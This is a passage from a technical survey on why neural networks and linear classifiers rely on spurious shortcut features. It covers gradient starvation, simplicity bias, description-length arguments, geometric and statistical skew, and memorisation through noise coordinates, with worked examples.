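The second phase lasts about (log log d)/η steps, where η is the learning rate. The shortcut weights grow exponentially because a unit's input and output weights speed up each other's growth. The weights on the core feature also grow exponentially, but they start far behind. An example pushes a unit consistently towards XOR only if the first two coordinates determine whether the unit is active, and at this stage the other coordinates usually do. The slab features of Shah and colleagues were slow to learn for much the same reason. By the end of this phase, the network's prediction for almost any input is the value of the third coordinate.

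The third phase takes up most of the training. Majority examples now have a margin of about γ and minority examples a margin of about −γ. At each step, the shortcut weights grow in proportion to

1 − q − 1/(1 + e^(−γ))

This shrinks as γ rises, so growth slows, but it stays positive as long as γ is below log((1 − q)/q). The gradient towards the core feature falls roughly as e^(−γ), because the network has become confident on the majority examples. Each minority example still contributes a large gradient, but there are too few of them to make up the difference. This is the same mechanism that causes gradient starvation, but in a network that learns its own features.

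The theorem assumes that the minority share shrinks faster than 1/log d as the number of coordinates, d, grows. After about log(d)/η steps, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority group and to 0 on the minority group. That many steps would be enough to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent, so the shortcut prevents the network from learning it. The theorem does not cover longer training.

### Suppression as a delay

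The outcome seems to differ when the minority share is constant, because the margin γ eventually overshoots log((1 − q)/q), the shortcut weights start to shrink and the core feature can grow. LaBonte and Muthukumar call their evidence for this case preliminary. In simulations with 100 coordinates, ten hidden units and a large enough minority share, several units began to learn XOR at around step 500. Networks with 50 units eventually classified both groups perfectly when the minority share was large.

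They also analysed an idealised version with a single unit. Suppose the shortcut's margin has settled at log((1 − q)/q). Majority examples then have a pull of q and minority examples a pull of 1 − q. Weighted by group size, the total pull towards the core feature is

(1 − q)q + q(1 − q) = 2q(1 − q)

The core weight grows exponentially at this rate times log((1 − q)/q) and eventually overtakes the shortcut weight. The table applies their formula to a core weight that starts at 0.01. One unit of time is 1/η steps, or 20 steps at the learning rate of 0.05 used in the simulations.

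| Minority share | Margin from the shortcut | Pull towards the core feature | Time until the core feature overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 0.18 | 13 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 0.095 | 18 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.020 | 59 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.002 | 404 |

The pull is 0.5 at the start of training, and a 5% minority, as in Waterbirds, preserves about a fifth of it. The delay grows much longer as the minority shrinks, but it becomes infinite only if the minority disappears. The calculation is idealised and leaves out interactions between units, so the figures show the trend rather than predict values for a real network.

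Experiments on harder features show the same pattern. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, used parity functions, which multiply several inputs of +1 or −1. In one example, the core feature was the product of ten inputs and the shortcut was the product of four others. They trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden units on a continuous supply of new examples. Simpler shortcuts delayed learning of the core feature more, but even a shortcut nearly as complex as the core feature caused some delay. Making the shortcut more reliable barely affected the delay up to a threshold, then increased it steeply. Even when the shortcut agreed with the label 99% of the time, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly.

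Networks sometimes learn the core and shortcut features at the same time. Qiu and colleagues found this when both features were "staircase" functions, which build a complicated rule from simpler ones, starting with x₁, then x₁x₂, then x₁x₂x₃ and so on. Methods such as *Just Train Twice* can then fail completely, because they identify minority examples from a network's early mistakes.

These theorems and experiments rely on fresh data, which a real training set cannot provide. On Waterbirds, the network sees the same few minority images repeatedly. Once it has memorised them, their margins are large and positive, so they contribute as little to the gradient as any other confidently classified example. The gradient towards the core feature could then become negligible before the network has learned it. This would fit the gap between training and test accuracy on the Waterbirds minority group.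 It is also consistent with Qiu and colleagues' finding that the shortcuts that slowed learning on unlimited data led to worse performance on limited training sets.

### Choosing the shortest description

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, address the amount of data directly, without following the training process. They start from the minimum description length principle, which says that the best model of a dataset is the one that allows the shortest complete description of it. Imagine sending someone the labels for N images they already have. You could send a predictive rule p, followed by the corrections needed wherever the rule predicts badly. On average, the total length in bits, apart from a constant that is the same for every rule, is

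L(p) + N × D(p)

L(p) is the length of the rule, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that the rule needs compared with the best possible predictor. A shortcut usually has a small L and a larger D, while a core feature has a large L and a D near zero. The core feature gives the shorter description once N exceeds

(L_core − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_core)

The difference in D between a shortcut that is right 95% of the time and a perfect core feature is about 0.29 bits per label, or roughly 1,370 bits over the 4,795 Waterbirds images. The bird rule would therefore be preferred only if its description were at most 1,370 bits longer than that of the background rule.

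Nobody can compute the shortest possible description of a rule, so Marty and colleagues estimated L by how many examples a network needs to learn the rule. They trained networks on growing amounts of data in which only one feature carried information, and added up the extra prediction error each network made before reaching its final performance. So "simple" here means "learnable from few examples". The estimate reflects the biases of gradient descent, but it is measured for each feature separately, so it can still give the wrong prediction of which feature a network will use when both are present.

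The test task was to classify handwritten digits by whether they were 5 or higher. In one version, the digit always determined the label, while the colour predicted it correctly 75% of the time. Networks with two hidden layers relied on colour when they had few training images and on the digit when they had many.

In another version, more data had the opposite effect. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so the digit predicted the label correctly only 85% of the time. Each image also carried one of 100 small watermark patterns, which revealed how colour and label were related in that image. A network that memorised all the patterns could combine them with the colour to predict even the flipped labels. Networks trained on a moderate amount of data relied on the digit, but with more data they switched to the watermarks, which would be useless in a new setting.

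Across many versions of the two tasks, the predicted dataset sizes for the switch closely matched the observed ones, with a correlation of 0.976. The switch came earlier when the colour was less reliable and later when there were more watermark patterns to memorise. Real networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden jump because it includes only rules that use one kind of feature at a time. The experiments used only small networks and simple images.

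This claim differs from the one about XOR, where every training step uses new examples, so training longer also means using more data. Marty and colleagues trained a new network for each dataset size and stopped once it no longer improved. If they are right, a network with too little data will keep the shortcut however long it trains. They also suggest that pretraining shortens the description of a complex rule, which would let networks learn a core feature from fewer examples. That may be one reason pretrained networks do as well as they do on Waterbirds.

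### Easy features inside the network

Even when a network has fully learned a harder feature, an easier one can account for more of the variation in its internal activations. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained four-layer networks to report two features of 32 binary inputs through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer.

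Gradient starvation cannot explain the gap, because each feature had its own output and labels, so confidence about the easy feature did not reduce the error on the hard one. The easy feature's share of the variation kept growing while the network learned the hard feature. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Part of the remaining gap arose because a network can compute a hard feature through many different intermediate steps. When Lampinen and colleagues counted all the activity related to the four inputs, the gap disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first.

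This dominance affects later training. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on top of these networks, using labels that both features predicted equally well. The classifiers used both features equally when both were weak predictors, but preferred the easy one when both were strong. A final linear step had been enough to output either feature, so both were linear in the last hidden layer, and a difference in linearity cannot explain the preference. A plausible cause is the easy feature's larger variation.

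The pattern has exceptions. ResNets trained to identify the colour, texture and shape of single objects represented shape most strongly, even though they learned colour first. Networks trained with Adam and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, ended up slightly favouring the hard feature.

Networks also tend to keep shortcuts after learning the core feature. In the experiments by Qiu and colleagues and the simulations by LaBonte and Muthukumar, separate groups of units learned the two features, and the shortcut group remained. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data can help, mainly by reducing the weights on the shortcut units. A high learning rate may have a similar effect during training. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), occasional large updates, presumably caused by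 misclassified minority examples, reset units that relied on colour.

That kind of repair works only if the network still has the core feature. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) tested this by training pairs of image classifiers side by side, one on data with a shortcut and one on data without it, with some layers shared between them. They used Waterbirds, photographs of faces, and CIFAR-10 images with digits as watermarks. Early layers reduced accuracy mostly by encoding the shortcut, and later layers mostly by losing core features that would have been useful on clean data. No single group of layers accounted for the whole loss. In real image classifiers, a shortcut can therefore coexist with the core feature and also partly displace it.

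### When suppression lasts

An easy feature can permanently suppress the core feature if the training data contain no minority examples. The gradient towards the core feature then shrinks as the network fits the majority examples, as probably happened when Shah and colleagues stacked digits on photographs. Suppression can also last if the network memorises the few minority examples it has, if the training set is too small for the core feature to give the shorter description, or if training stops too soon. When new minority examples keep arriving and make up a constant share of the data, the evidence so far suggests that the network learns the core feature late rather than never.

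In nearly all of this work, the core feature is harder to learn than the shortcut: an XOR versus a single coordinate, a product of ten inputs versus a product of four, or a digit's shape versus its colour. If the core feature were as easy to learn as the shortcut and predicted better, the description-length account predicts that a learner would favour it at every dataset size.

The starvation theorem requires only that one feature be stronger than the other, so in principle both could be linear. But it assumes a fixed kernel, weight decay and two weakly mixed patterns. These patterns need not correspond to features such as a bird and its background. The theorem also does not cover the linear task that Puli and colleagues constructed.

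In the simpler two-coordinate example from Nagarajan and colleagues, a linear model cannot memorise the minority examples. Their gradients keep shifting the weights until the core coordinate outweighs the shortcut, so the shortcut cannot permanently block the core feature. None of these accounts determines how much weight the shortcut keeps after that.

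## An easy task that neither explanation covers (2020–2021)

Nagarajan and colleagues wanted the easiest possible task on which training still leaves a model relying on the shortcut. As in their two-coordinate example, a linear model should be able to classify just as accurately without it.

### Five constraints and what they rule out

They defined such tasks by five constraints. Each rules out a less fundamental reason for failure, and for each they described a task that leads to failure because it breaks that constraint.

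1. The core feature predicts the label perfectly in every setting. Since the models are linear, a linear function of the core feature must get every label right. This rules out the statistical explanation, in which the shortcut adds information that the core feature lacks. It also rules out simplicity bias, which needs a nonlinear core feature such as XOR or the slabs. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, had already studied shortcuts in linear models, but in their main simulations the core feature's noise had 100 times the variance of the shortcut's.

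2. The core feature has the same distribution in training and testing. Otherwise a model can fail without any shortcut. Suppose the true threshold is −0.5, but all training examples lie at 2 or 3 on one side of zero and at −2 or −3 on the other. A model that puts its threshold halfway between the classes, at 0, will get a positive test example at −0.4 wrong.

3. Once the label is fixed, the shortcut is independent of the core feature. This excludes the mechanism that Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, proposed, which needs the two to be related. For example, if core and shortcut always add up to 1 in one class and −1 in the other, their sum separates the classes neatly, and a model has good reason to use both.

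4. The shortcut is a single number that is either B or −B in training. This excludes large collections of weak shortcuts. In one experiment, a handwritten digit came with a second layer of 784 faint pixels, each of which matched the label only 55% or 60% of the time. At 55%, a majority vote of the pixels is still right for about 99.7% of images. When every pixel disagreed with the label at test time, the network's accuracy fell to zero.

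5. The core feature and the shortcut occupy separate input coordinates. In a task that breaks this rule, the researchers drew a line across one colour channel of every CIFAR-10 photograph, whatever its class, and made the line brighter at test time. A ResNet lost at least 27% accuracy. When they first erased the photograph from that channel, so that it held only the line, the brighter line did no harm.

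### Which separating line training approaches

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent picks out one of the many linear classifiers that can separate the same data. If the data are linearly separable and the steps are small enough, then from any starting point the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder that grows much more slowly

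Here ŵ is the max-margin classifier, the smallest-norm weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. The weights grow without limit, but their direction approaches that of ŵ. Only the direction affects which class the model predicts.

This again happens because an example's pull on the weights shrinks as its margin m grows, and is close to e^(−m) at large margins. If two examples have margins of 1 and 2, multiplying all the weights by 10 raises the margins to 10 and 20, and the first example then pulls about 22,000 times as hard as the second. Eventually only the examples closest to the boundary still move the weights. The weights therefore end up as a weighted sum of those examples, each multiplied by its label, which is the condition that identifies the max-margin classifier.

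For the four points of the two-coordinate task, the max-margin classifier takes two lines to work out. With the core coordinate equal to the label and the shortcut at B or −B, the condition that every margin be at least 1 becomes

majority: w_core + B · w_short ≥ 1

minority: w_core − B · w_short ≥ 1

Adding the two inequalities gives w_core ≥ 1. The smallest weights that satisfy both are w_core = 1 and w_short = 0, so in the limit the model does not use the shortcut.

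This holds for any B and any share of minority examples above zero. Without minority examples, only the first condition would remain, and the solution would be w_core = 1/(1 + B²) and w_short = B/(1 + B²). With B = 10, the shortcut would supply 99% of the output, and adding one minority example of each class would reduce that to zero.

Real images behaved differently. Nagarajan and colleagues divided handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9 and passed each image through 50,000 random ReLU units, which made the classes linearly separable. The units' outputs were the core feature. The shortcut was one extra number, 100 or −100, with a magnitude about a tenth of the core vector's length. They computed the max-margin classifier and tested it on digits whose shortcut always disagreed with the label. As the shortcut's reliability in training rose from 50% to 100%, test accuracy fell steadily. Two classes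 of CIFAR-10 photographs gave similar results.

### Geometric skew

In the four-point task, every example is equally far from the boundary along the core feature. Real examples vary in this distance, and a larger sample is more likely to contain a few hard ones close to the boundary. A classifier needs larger weights to fit these hard examples with a margin of 1. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the norm of the max-margin classifier on the core features grew with the number of training images, for both digits and photographs. They suspect rare, hard examples are the reason but take the growth itself as given.

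The minority group is a small sample, so it usually lacks the hardest examples. If one image in 100 is hard, a majority of 1,000 images will contain about ten of them, while a minority of ten has a 90% chance of containing none. Separating the minority group by the core feature then takes much smaller weights than separating the whole training set. Nagarajan and colleagues call this gap a geometric skew.

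To see its effect, let B = 1, and suppose the hardest majority example is 0.2 from the boundary along the core coordinate, while the hardest minority example is 1 away. The conditions become

majority: 0.2 · w_core + w_short ≥ 1

minority: w_core − w_short ≥ 1

A model that uses only the core feature needs w_core = 5. The max-margin solution has w_core = 1.67 and w_short = 0.67, with a norm of only 1.80. The shortcut provides most of the margin on the hard majority examples, and a little extra core weight offsets the shortcut on the minority examples, so the model classifies all the training data correctly. But it misclassifies new minority examples less than 0.4 from the boundary, which the core feature alone would have classified correctly.

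The general proof compares the same two costs. Let N_all be the smallest norm with which core weights alone can fit the whole training set, N_min the smallest norm with which they can fit the minority (without putting any majority example on the wrong side), and s = B · w_short the shortcut's contribution to a majority example's margin. One available classifier sets s = 1, which takes care of the majority, and doubles the core weights for the minority to make up for the 1 that the shortcut subtracts. Its norm is at most

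√(4 N_min² + 1/B²)

The max-margin classifier cannot have a larger norm than this. Yet if the shortcut contributes s (up to 1), the core weights must supply a margin of at least 1 − s on every example, which requires a norm of at least (1 − s) N_all. Putting the two together, and leaving out 1/B² on the assumption that the shortcut is large, gives approximately

s ≥ 1 − 2 N_min / N_all

If fitting the minority requires a tenth of the norm required to fit the full set, the shortcut contributes at least 0.8 to a majority example's margin. Reversing the shortcut then lowers that margin by at least 1.6, which is enough to misclassify an example with a margin of 1.

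There is also an upper limit on s. To outweigh the shortcut, the core weights must give minority examples a margin of 1 + s, which requires a norm of at least (1 + s) times N_min, the norm needed for the minority. Ignoring the shortcut needs a norm of only N_all, so s can be at most about N_all/N_min − 1, which shrinks to zero as the two norms become equal.

The clearest figures come from a small dataset on obesity, with 20 inputs about people's bodies and habits. A max-margin classifier trained on the original data gave almost no weight to whether a person used public transport (0.008 of the total norm) and got every test example right. The researchers then picked a training set in which public transport use agreed with the label for 581 people and disagreed for 10. Public transport's share of the norm rose to 0.12. Accuracy was 99.5% on test examples where public transport use agreed with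 the label, but 57.2% where it disagreed.

They also looked for the effect in neural networks. In one task, they drew coloured lines on CIFAR-10 photographs, with one colour pattern for each of the ten classes. The pattern matched the class in half of the training images and was one of the other nine in the rest. A ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 10% without this correlation. A network has no simple equivalent of the max-margin norm, so they measured how far its weights moved from their starting values while fitting the data. This distance also generally grew with the size of the training set, although it levelled off when they gradually lowered the learning rate. The result is consistent with a geometric skew but does not establish that the skew caused the drop in accuracy.

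In a stranger case, a ResNet learned to classify photographs of cats and dogs. About 20 of the 18,000 training images were tinted green and the rest blue, with no connection between tint and animal. The network's accuracy fell by at least 20% on green test images. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the drop to a hidden shortcut. The sum of the blue and green channels shows the animal the same way in every image. Their difference also shows the animal, but as a negative in the green images. A pattern in the difference that indicates "dog" in nearly all the training data therefore counts against "dog" in green images. The problem diminished when a tenth of the training images were green.

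Geometric skew can also explain a puzzling result on Waterbirds from the 2020 paper by Sagawa and colleagues. They trained linear classifiers on random combinations of features from a pretrained network, and gave minority examples extra weight in the loss so that each group counted equally. A classifier with 90 random features, too few to fit the training set, had a worst-group test error of 26.6%. Classifiers with enough features to fit every training example had worst-group test errors of at least 42.4%.

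Extra weight cannot help much in the second case, because the max-margin classifier must still give every example a margin of at least 1, however much that example counts in the loss. Discarding most of the majority group changes these conditions and narrows the gap between the two norms. Sagawa and colleagues found that this worked far better. They explained the result by suggesting that large models tend to learn solutions that require memorising fewer examples. This is similar to the explanation based on norms, but the latter still applies when the core feature has no noise.

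### Statistical skew

The four-point task has no geometric skew, so the shortcut's weight should go to zero. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a linear model on 2,048 such points with B = 1 and found that the weight seemed to get stuck well above zero, at a higher level when the shortcut was more reliable in training. They call this second cause a statistical skew, and it arises because real training stops after a finite time.

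At the start of training, all examples contribute about equally to the gradient. If the shortcut is right in a fraction p of them, the first steps increase w_core and w_short in the ratio 1 to (2p − 1)B, so the model picks up the correlation immediately. Later gradients reduce the shortcut's relative weight, but they are small because the loss is already small.

The equations have an exact solution if B = 1, the weights start at zero, the steps are tiny and the loss is e^(−m), which behaves like cross-entropy at large margins:

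w_core + w_short = ln(1 + 2pt)

w_core − w_short = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

Here t is the learning rate times the number of steps. The table applies this solution to two levels of reliability.

| t | Loss, shortcut 95% reliable | w_short / w_core, 95% reliable | w_short / w_core, 75% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

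The loss falls as 1/t, but the ratio w_short/w_core falls only as 1/ln t, so halving it late in training requires squaring the training time. The ratio falls only because w_core keeps growing, while w_short rises towards a limit of ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), or 1.47 at 95% reliability.

Soudry and colleagues had already shown that the direction of the weights generally converges at a rate of 1/log t, and Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, had found a similar rate even for data that are only partly separable. Neither result explains why a more reliable shortcut should fade more slowly. The new theorem does, for any easy task in which the core feature is distributed identically in the majority and minority groups. It puts the shortcut's share of the output, relative to the core feature's, at no more than a constant times

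ln(p/(1 − p)) / ln t

with a lower limit that also falls as 1/ln t and rises with p. Both limits are zero when p = 0.5. The slow rate belongs to ordinary gradient descent with fixed steps. *Implicit bias of any algorithm* (2020) cites a proof that much more aggressive step sizes bring the convergence rate to 1/t.

To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each of 30,000 digit images, one with a shortcut that matched the label and one with a shortcut that contradicted it. This control set has neither a statistical nor a geometric skew. They then duplicated the matching images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new points to fit, so they create only a statistical skew. A network trained on the enlarged set was more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut than one trained on the control set. A ResNet gave the same result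 on CIFAR-10 photographs with coloured lines.

The two causes call for different remedies. Repeating minority examples until the groups are equal in size removes a statistical skew but does nothing about a geometric one, for the same reason that extra weight failed on Waterbirds. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest countering geometric skew by requiring larger margins on minority examples than on majority ones, and in a later talk they recommended combining the two approaches. In *Avoiding Spurious Correlations*, Nguyen, Nagarajan and Neyshabur (2021) interpreted existing methods against shortcuts as fixes for one cause or the other. They also warned that the group labels in standard datasets do not fully capture the shortcuts present, which limits any remedy that depends on knowing which examples are in the minority.

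### How much the two skews explain

Nagarajan and colleagues also claim the converse, that a linear model does not use the shortcut in easy tasks when neither skew is present. Their upper limits support this, since one goes to zero as the two norms become equal and the other goes to zero as the shortcut's reliability approaches 50%. They cautiously conclude that the two skews probably account for every failure of linear models trained by gradient descent on such tasks. However, each theorem treats only one skew, and most real datasets would have both.

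Even the ResNet trained on the control photographs, which had neither skew, was not completely robust to changes in the coloured lines. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect this has causes specific to how neural networks learn features. In *Evaluating the Impact of Geometric and Statistical Skews on Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Performance*, Lynch, Kaddour and Silva built a dataset without any source of spurious correlation they could think of between its interpretable factors, and classifiers still did worse on data from a new distribution.

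*Position* (2026), an essay on research practice, cites a 2020 paper by Lyu and Li that extends the max-margin theorem from linear models to homogeneous networks. In a homogeneous network, multiplying all the weights by a positive number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. But the limits on the shortcut's contribution do not automatically extend to these networks, because a network changes its features as it trains. The proof by LaBonte and Muthukumar covers a network that changes its features, but only on the harder XOR task.

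A more basic limitation is that a positive shortcut weight need not reduce accuracy much. In the worked example of geometric skew, the model misclassifies new minority examples only if they are less than 0.4 from the boundary. If their distances were spread evenly between 0.2 and 2, it would classify 89% of them correctly. Puli and colleagues give an example with a positive shortcut weight and 100% test accuracy. Even in the obesity data, accuracy on the minority was 57.2%, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

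Statistical skew is even less harmful in the four-point task. With B = 1, minority examples have a positive margin from the first step onwards, so the model fails only if the shortcut is stronger at test time than in training. With B = 10 and a 95% reliable shortcut, the model misclassifies the minority at first, but under the same equations it classifies them correctly by about t = 8, when the loss is still around 0.1. Slow convergence therefore cannot explain why a model keeps misclassifying the minority after its loss is almost zero.

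Puli and colleagues also object that the analysis does not distinguish relying on the core feature from relying on noise. With 50,000 random features and at most 6,400 images, a classifier can fit the minority digits by their shapes or by memorising them, and the norm is low either way. Their theorem, for a linear model that can have fewer weights than training examples, treats noise separately and shows when accuracy on the minority falls below chance.

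## A perfect linear predictor that training passes over (2023)

Puli and colleagues took a task much like the four-point one and added many coordinates of random noise. The noise is unrelated to the label, but it lets a linear model memorise individual examples. As a result, even though a single weight on one coordinate would solve the task, the model can fit every training example with almost zero loss and still do worse than guessing once the shortcut stops working.

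### The data and the trained models

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. In training, the shortcut value z equals y with probability 0.9 and −y otherwise. The input is the list

x = (B · z, y, δ)

where δ stands for d − 2 independent random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and d is the total number of coordinates. The second coordinate is a perfect linear core feature. The constant B, which is greater than 1, makes the shortcut larger than the core feature.

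In their main run, Puli and colleagues used 300 coordinates, B = 10 and 1,000 training examples. They tested the model on 1,000 new examples with the correlation reversed, so that the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. A model that used only the core feature would score 100% on this test, and one that used only the shortcut would score 10%.

After 50,000 passes through the data, the model classified all the training examples correctly and had a training loss of about 10⁻⁹, but its test accuracy was below 40%. It got about 90% of new majority examples right and about 30% of new minority examples. If it had relied more on the core feature than on the shortcut, its accuracy would have been at least 50% on both groups. It missed about 10% of the new majority examples, even though the core feature and the shortcut agree on all of them, because the weights it had placed on the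 noise coordinates to fit its training examples randomly disturbed its predictions on new ones.

A small neural network with 200 hidden units, trained on 3,000 examples of 100 coordinates each, failed in the same way. After 40,000 passes, its training loss was below 10⁻¹⁰, but its test accuracy was still under 40%.

### When memorising is cheaper than using the core feature

Puli and colleagues base their explanation on the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest norm of all classifiers that give every training example a margin of at least 1. One can therefore compare different ways of fitting the data by their squared norm (the sum of the squared weights) to see which has the smallest.

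Suppose the training set has 2,000 examples with 1,000 coordinates each, B = 10, and only five minority examples. A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1 on it, so its weight norm is 1.

The alternative puts a weight of 0.1 on the shortcut coordinate. Since that coordinate is 10 or −10, the weight contributes 1 to the margin of every majority example and adds only 0.01 to the squared norm. It also contributes −1 to the margins of the five minority examples, so the noise coordinates have to add 2 to each of those margins.

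They can do this with small weights because random vectors with many coordinates are nearly at right angles. The dot product of an example's 998 noise values with themselves is about 998, while their dot product with another example's noise values is typically around √998, or 32, in size. Suppose the noise weights are a minority example's own noise values, multiplied by its label and by 2/998. That example then gains a margin of 2, while any other example gains or loses only about 0.06. Doing this for all five minority examples adds 5 × 4/998, or 0.02, to the squared norm of the weights, which brings the total to 0.03.

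With k minority examples, the price of this shortcut-plus-noise classifier is approximately

4k/d + 1/B²

The estimate leaves out chance overlaps between noise vectors. In the example, the five sets of noise weights together shift a typical majority margin by about 0.14, and the margin of the worst-affected of the nearly 2,000 majority examples falls by about 0.5. Raising the shortcut weight and the noise weights enough to compensate brings the total weight size to between 0.06 and 0.08, still less than a tenth of what the core feature alone requires.

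A mixture of the two could be cheaper still, so this comparison does not settle which feature the max-margin classifier relies on more. For that, Puli and colleagues derived a minimum price for every classifier that relies on the core feature at least as much as on the shortcut. A simplified version of their argument averages the margins over all 2,000 examples. The core feature contributes w_core to the average, and the shortcut contributes at most the same amount again. The noise contributes at most the norm of its weights times the length of the average noise vector, which is about √(998/2,000), or 0.71. The average margin must be at least 1, so

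2 w_core + 0.71 ‖w_noise‖ ≥ 1

The smallest squared norm that satisfies this is 1/(4 + 0.5), or about 0.22. Every classifier that relies more on the core feature than on the shortcut therefore has a squared norm of at least 0.22. A classifier that uses the shortcut and noise can have a squared norm below 0.08, so the max-margin classifier must rely more on the shortcut.

The model also fails almost completely on new minority examples. The shortcut gives each of them a margin of about −1, and their noise, which was not in the training data, typically changes that by no more than about 0.2. The model has half as many weights as training examples, far too few to memorise the whole dataset, but it only has to memorise the five exceptions.

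### The theorem and its constants

Puli and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem. There are constants C₁, C₂ and N₀ such that, for more than N₀ training examples n, the max-margin classifier satisfies

B · w_short > w_core

with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), provided that

- k < n/10
- d ≥ C₁ k log(3n)
- B > C₂ √(d/k)

For the inequality to hold, the minority must be small, there must be enough noise coordinates to memorise each of its members, and the shortcut must be large enough to need only a small weight. Accuracy on new minority examples is then at most 50%, because the core feature and the shortcut together push them towards the wrong side and their noise is as likely to help as to hurt. A corollary covers models with fewer weights than training examples, which is important because earlier work had often blamed overparameterisation, meaning more weights than examples.

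The proof gives formulas for the constants. C₂ is about 0.69, but C₁ is about 5.6 million, which is far from practical. For the main run, which had about 100 minority examples, the theorem would require more than four billion coordinates instead of 300. The corollary requires over 100 million training examples before it applies to even one minority example. The numbers are this large because the proof uses loose bounds on how far random sums can deviate from their averages. The worked example above also misses the theorem's conditions by a wide margin, yet the conclusion still holds there. The theorem shows that max-margin training can produce a classifier that relies on the shortcut in such a task, but it gives no useful estimate of when that will happen.

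The main run also meets the other conditions only in part. B = 10 is large enough, but the expected size of the minority is exactly at the limit of a tenth of the training set, so about half of all random draws would exceed it.

More importantly, the price comparison comes out the other way for this run. With k = 100 and d = 300, the shortcut-plus-noise classifier costs about 4 × 100/300 + 0.01, or 1.34, which is more than the core feature's price of 1. Suppose a classifier takes a share c of the majority's margin from the core feature and the rest from the shortcut. Its price is then roughly

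c² + 1.34 (1 − c)²

which is lowest at c = 0.57. By this estimate, the max-margin classifier relies more on the core feature than on the shortcut and gets more than half of new minority examples right. Chance overlaps raise the price of memorising, so they push the balance further towards the core feature. But the trained model got only about 30% of new minority examples right.

The paper's most striking result therefore probably does not show the max-margin classifier. As Alavi also notes, gradient descent approaches the max-margin direction so slowly that a model can still be far from it after a great many steps. A training loss of 10⁻⁹ mostly means that the gradient has become tiny, and is no evidence that the model has reached that direction.

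But the number of noise coordinates matters. The run in which the model scored 100% despite a positive shortcut weight also had 1,000 examples, but only 200 noise coordinates, which was probably too few for the model to memorise the examples. For random data in these proportions, the shortcut and the noise can separate the training set without the core feature only if there are roughly 260 noise coordinates or more. The model could therefore just about avoid using the core feature with 300 coordinates, but not with 200.

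### The earlier explanations on this task

Both rules are linear, so a bias toward low frequencies gives no reason to prefer the shortcut here. Separating the classes along the shortcut takes only a tenth of the slope, but that is because the shortcut feature is larger, and rescaling the coordinates would remove the difference.

A bias toward linear features doesn't explain the shortcut either, because the two features are equally simple in that sense and the core feature predicts the label better.

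Size does explain why the model learns the shortcut first. By the same calculation as for the four-point task, the shortcut weight at first grows 8 times as fast as the core weight. Each unit of shortcut weight also changes the output 10 times as much as a unit of core weight, so the shortcut's contribution at first grows 80 times as fast.

But a head start does not explain why the model keeps using the shortcut. Without noise coordinates, the task is the same as the four-point one, where the minority examples keep changing the weights until the core feature outweighs the shortcut. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* with a similar dataset, in which the shortcut was five times as large as the core feature and agreed with the label 90% of the time. Without noise specific to each example, the model learned the shortcut first, then moved its boundary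 to the core feature and classified new minority examples well. With such noise, it memorised the minority examples and its boundary remained based on the shortcut.

Gradient starvation is harder to assess. Puli and colleagues argue that it does not apply, because the starvation theorem in *Gradient Starvation* assumes that each training example consists mostly of its own feature, with only a little of any other. For a linear model, this implies that any two inputs are nearly at right angles. In the task above, two examples with the same label and the same shortcut value have a dot product of

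B² + 1 + δ · δ′ = 101 + δ · δ′

where the last term is typically around 17 in size. Such examples are nowhere near at right angles, so the assumption fails.

This is a sound objection to using that theorem, but it does not rule out the process the theorem was meant to describe. Once the model is confident on the majority through the shortcut and on the minority through the noise, no example produces a large gradient towards the core feature. Bayat and colleagues explain their result similarly, saying that memorisation brings the loss close to zero, so training no longer pushes the model to learn anything else. Fading gradients may well be the better explanation of the model's behaviour over 50,000 passes in the 300-coordinate run, where the max-margin classifier appears to favour the core feature. The max-margin argument is the better explanation when minority examples are few and noise coordinates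 plentiful, since even unlimited training would then end at the shortcut.

### Trained networks with small margins

Puli and colleagues also dismiss simplicity bias more generally, writing that it describes only early training and does not explain why networks fail to learn a more predictive feature later. This fits the theorem by Shah and colleagues but not their experiments, in which networks still relied more on a linear feature that was right 95% of the time than on slabs that were always right, even after long training. The later theorem by Morwani and colleagues also describes the end of training. A bias toward simpler features can therefore outlast the early phase, whatever its cause.

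The max-margin account does not easily explain the small margins of those networks. If gradient descent maximises margins, the networks should have used the slabs as well.

Part of the conflict comes from two meanings of "margin". In the max-margin theorems, the margin is the output on the worst example relative to the size of the weights. Shah and colleagues measured the distance in input space from an example to the boundary. The two are the same for a linear model, where the distance is the output divided by the norm of the weights. They can differ for a network, because a boundary that bends around several slabs may need many hidden units with large weights, which would make the first kind of margin small even if every example is far from the boundary.

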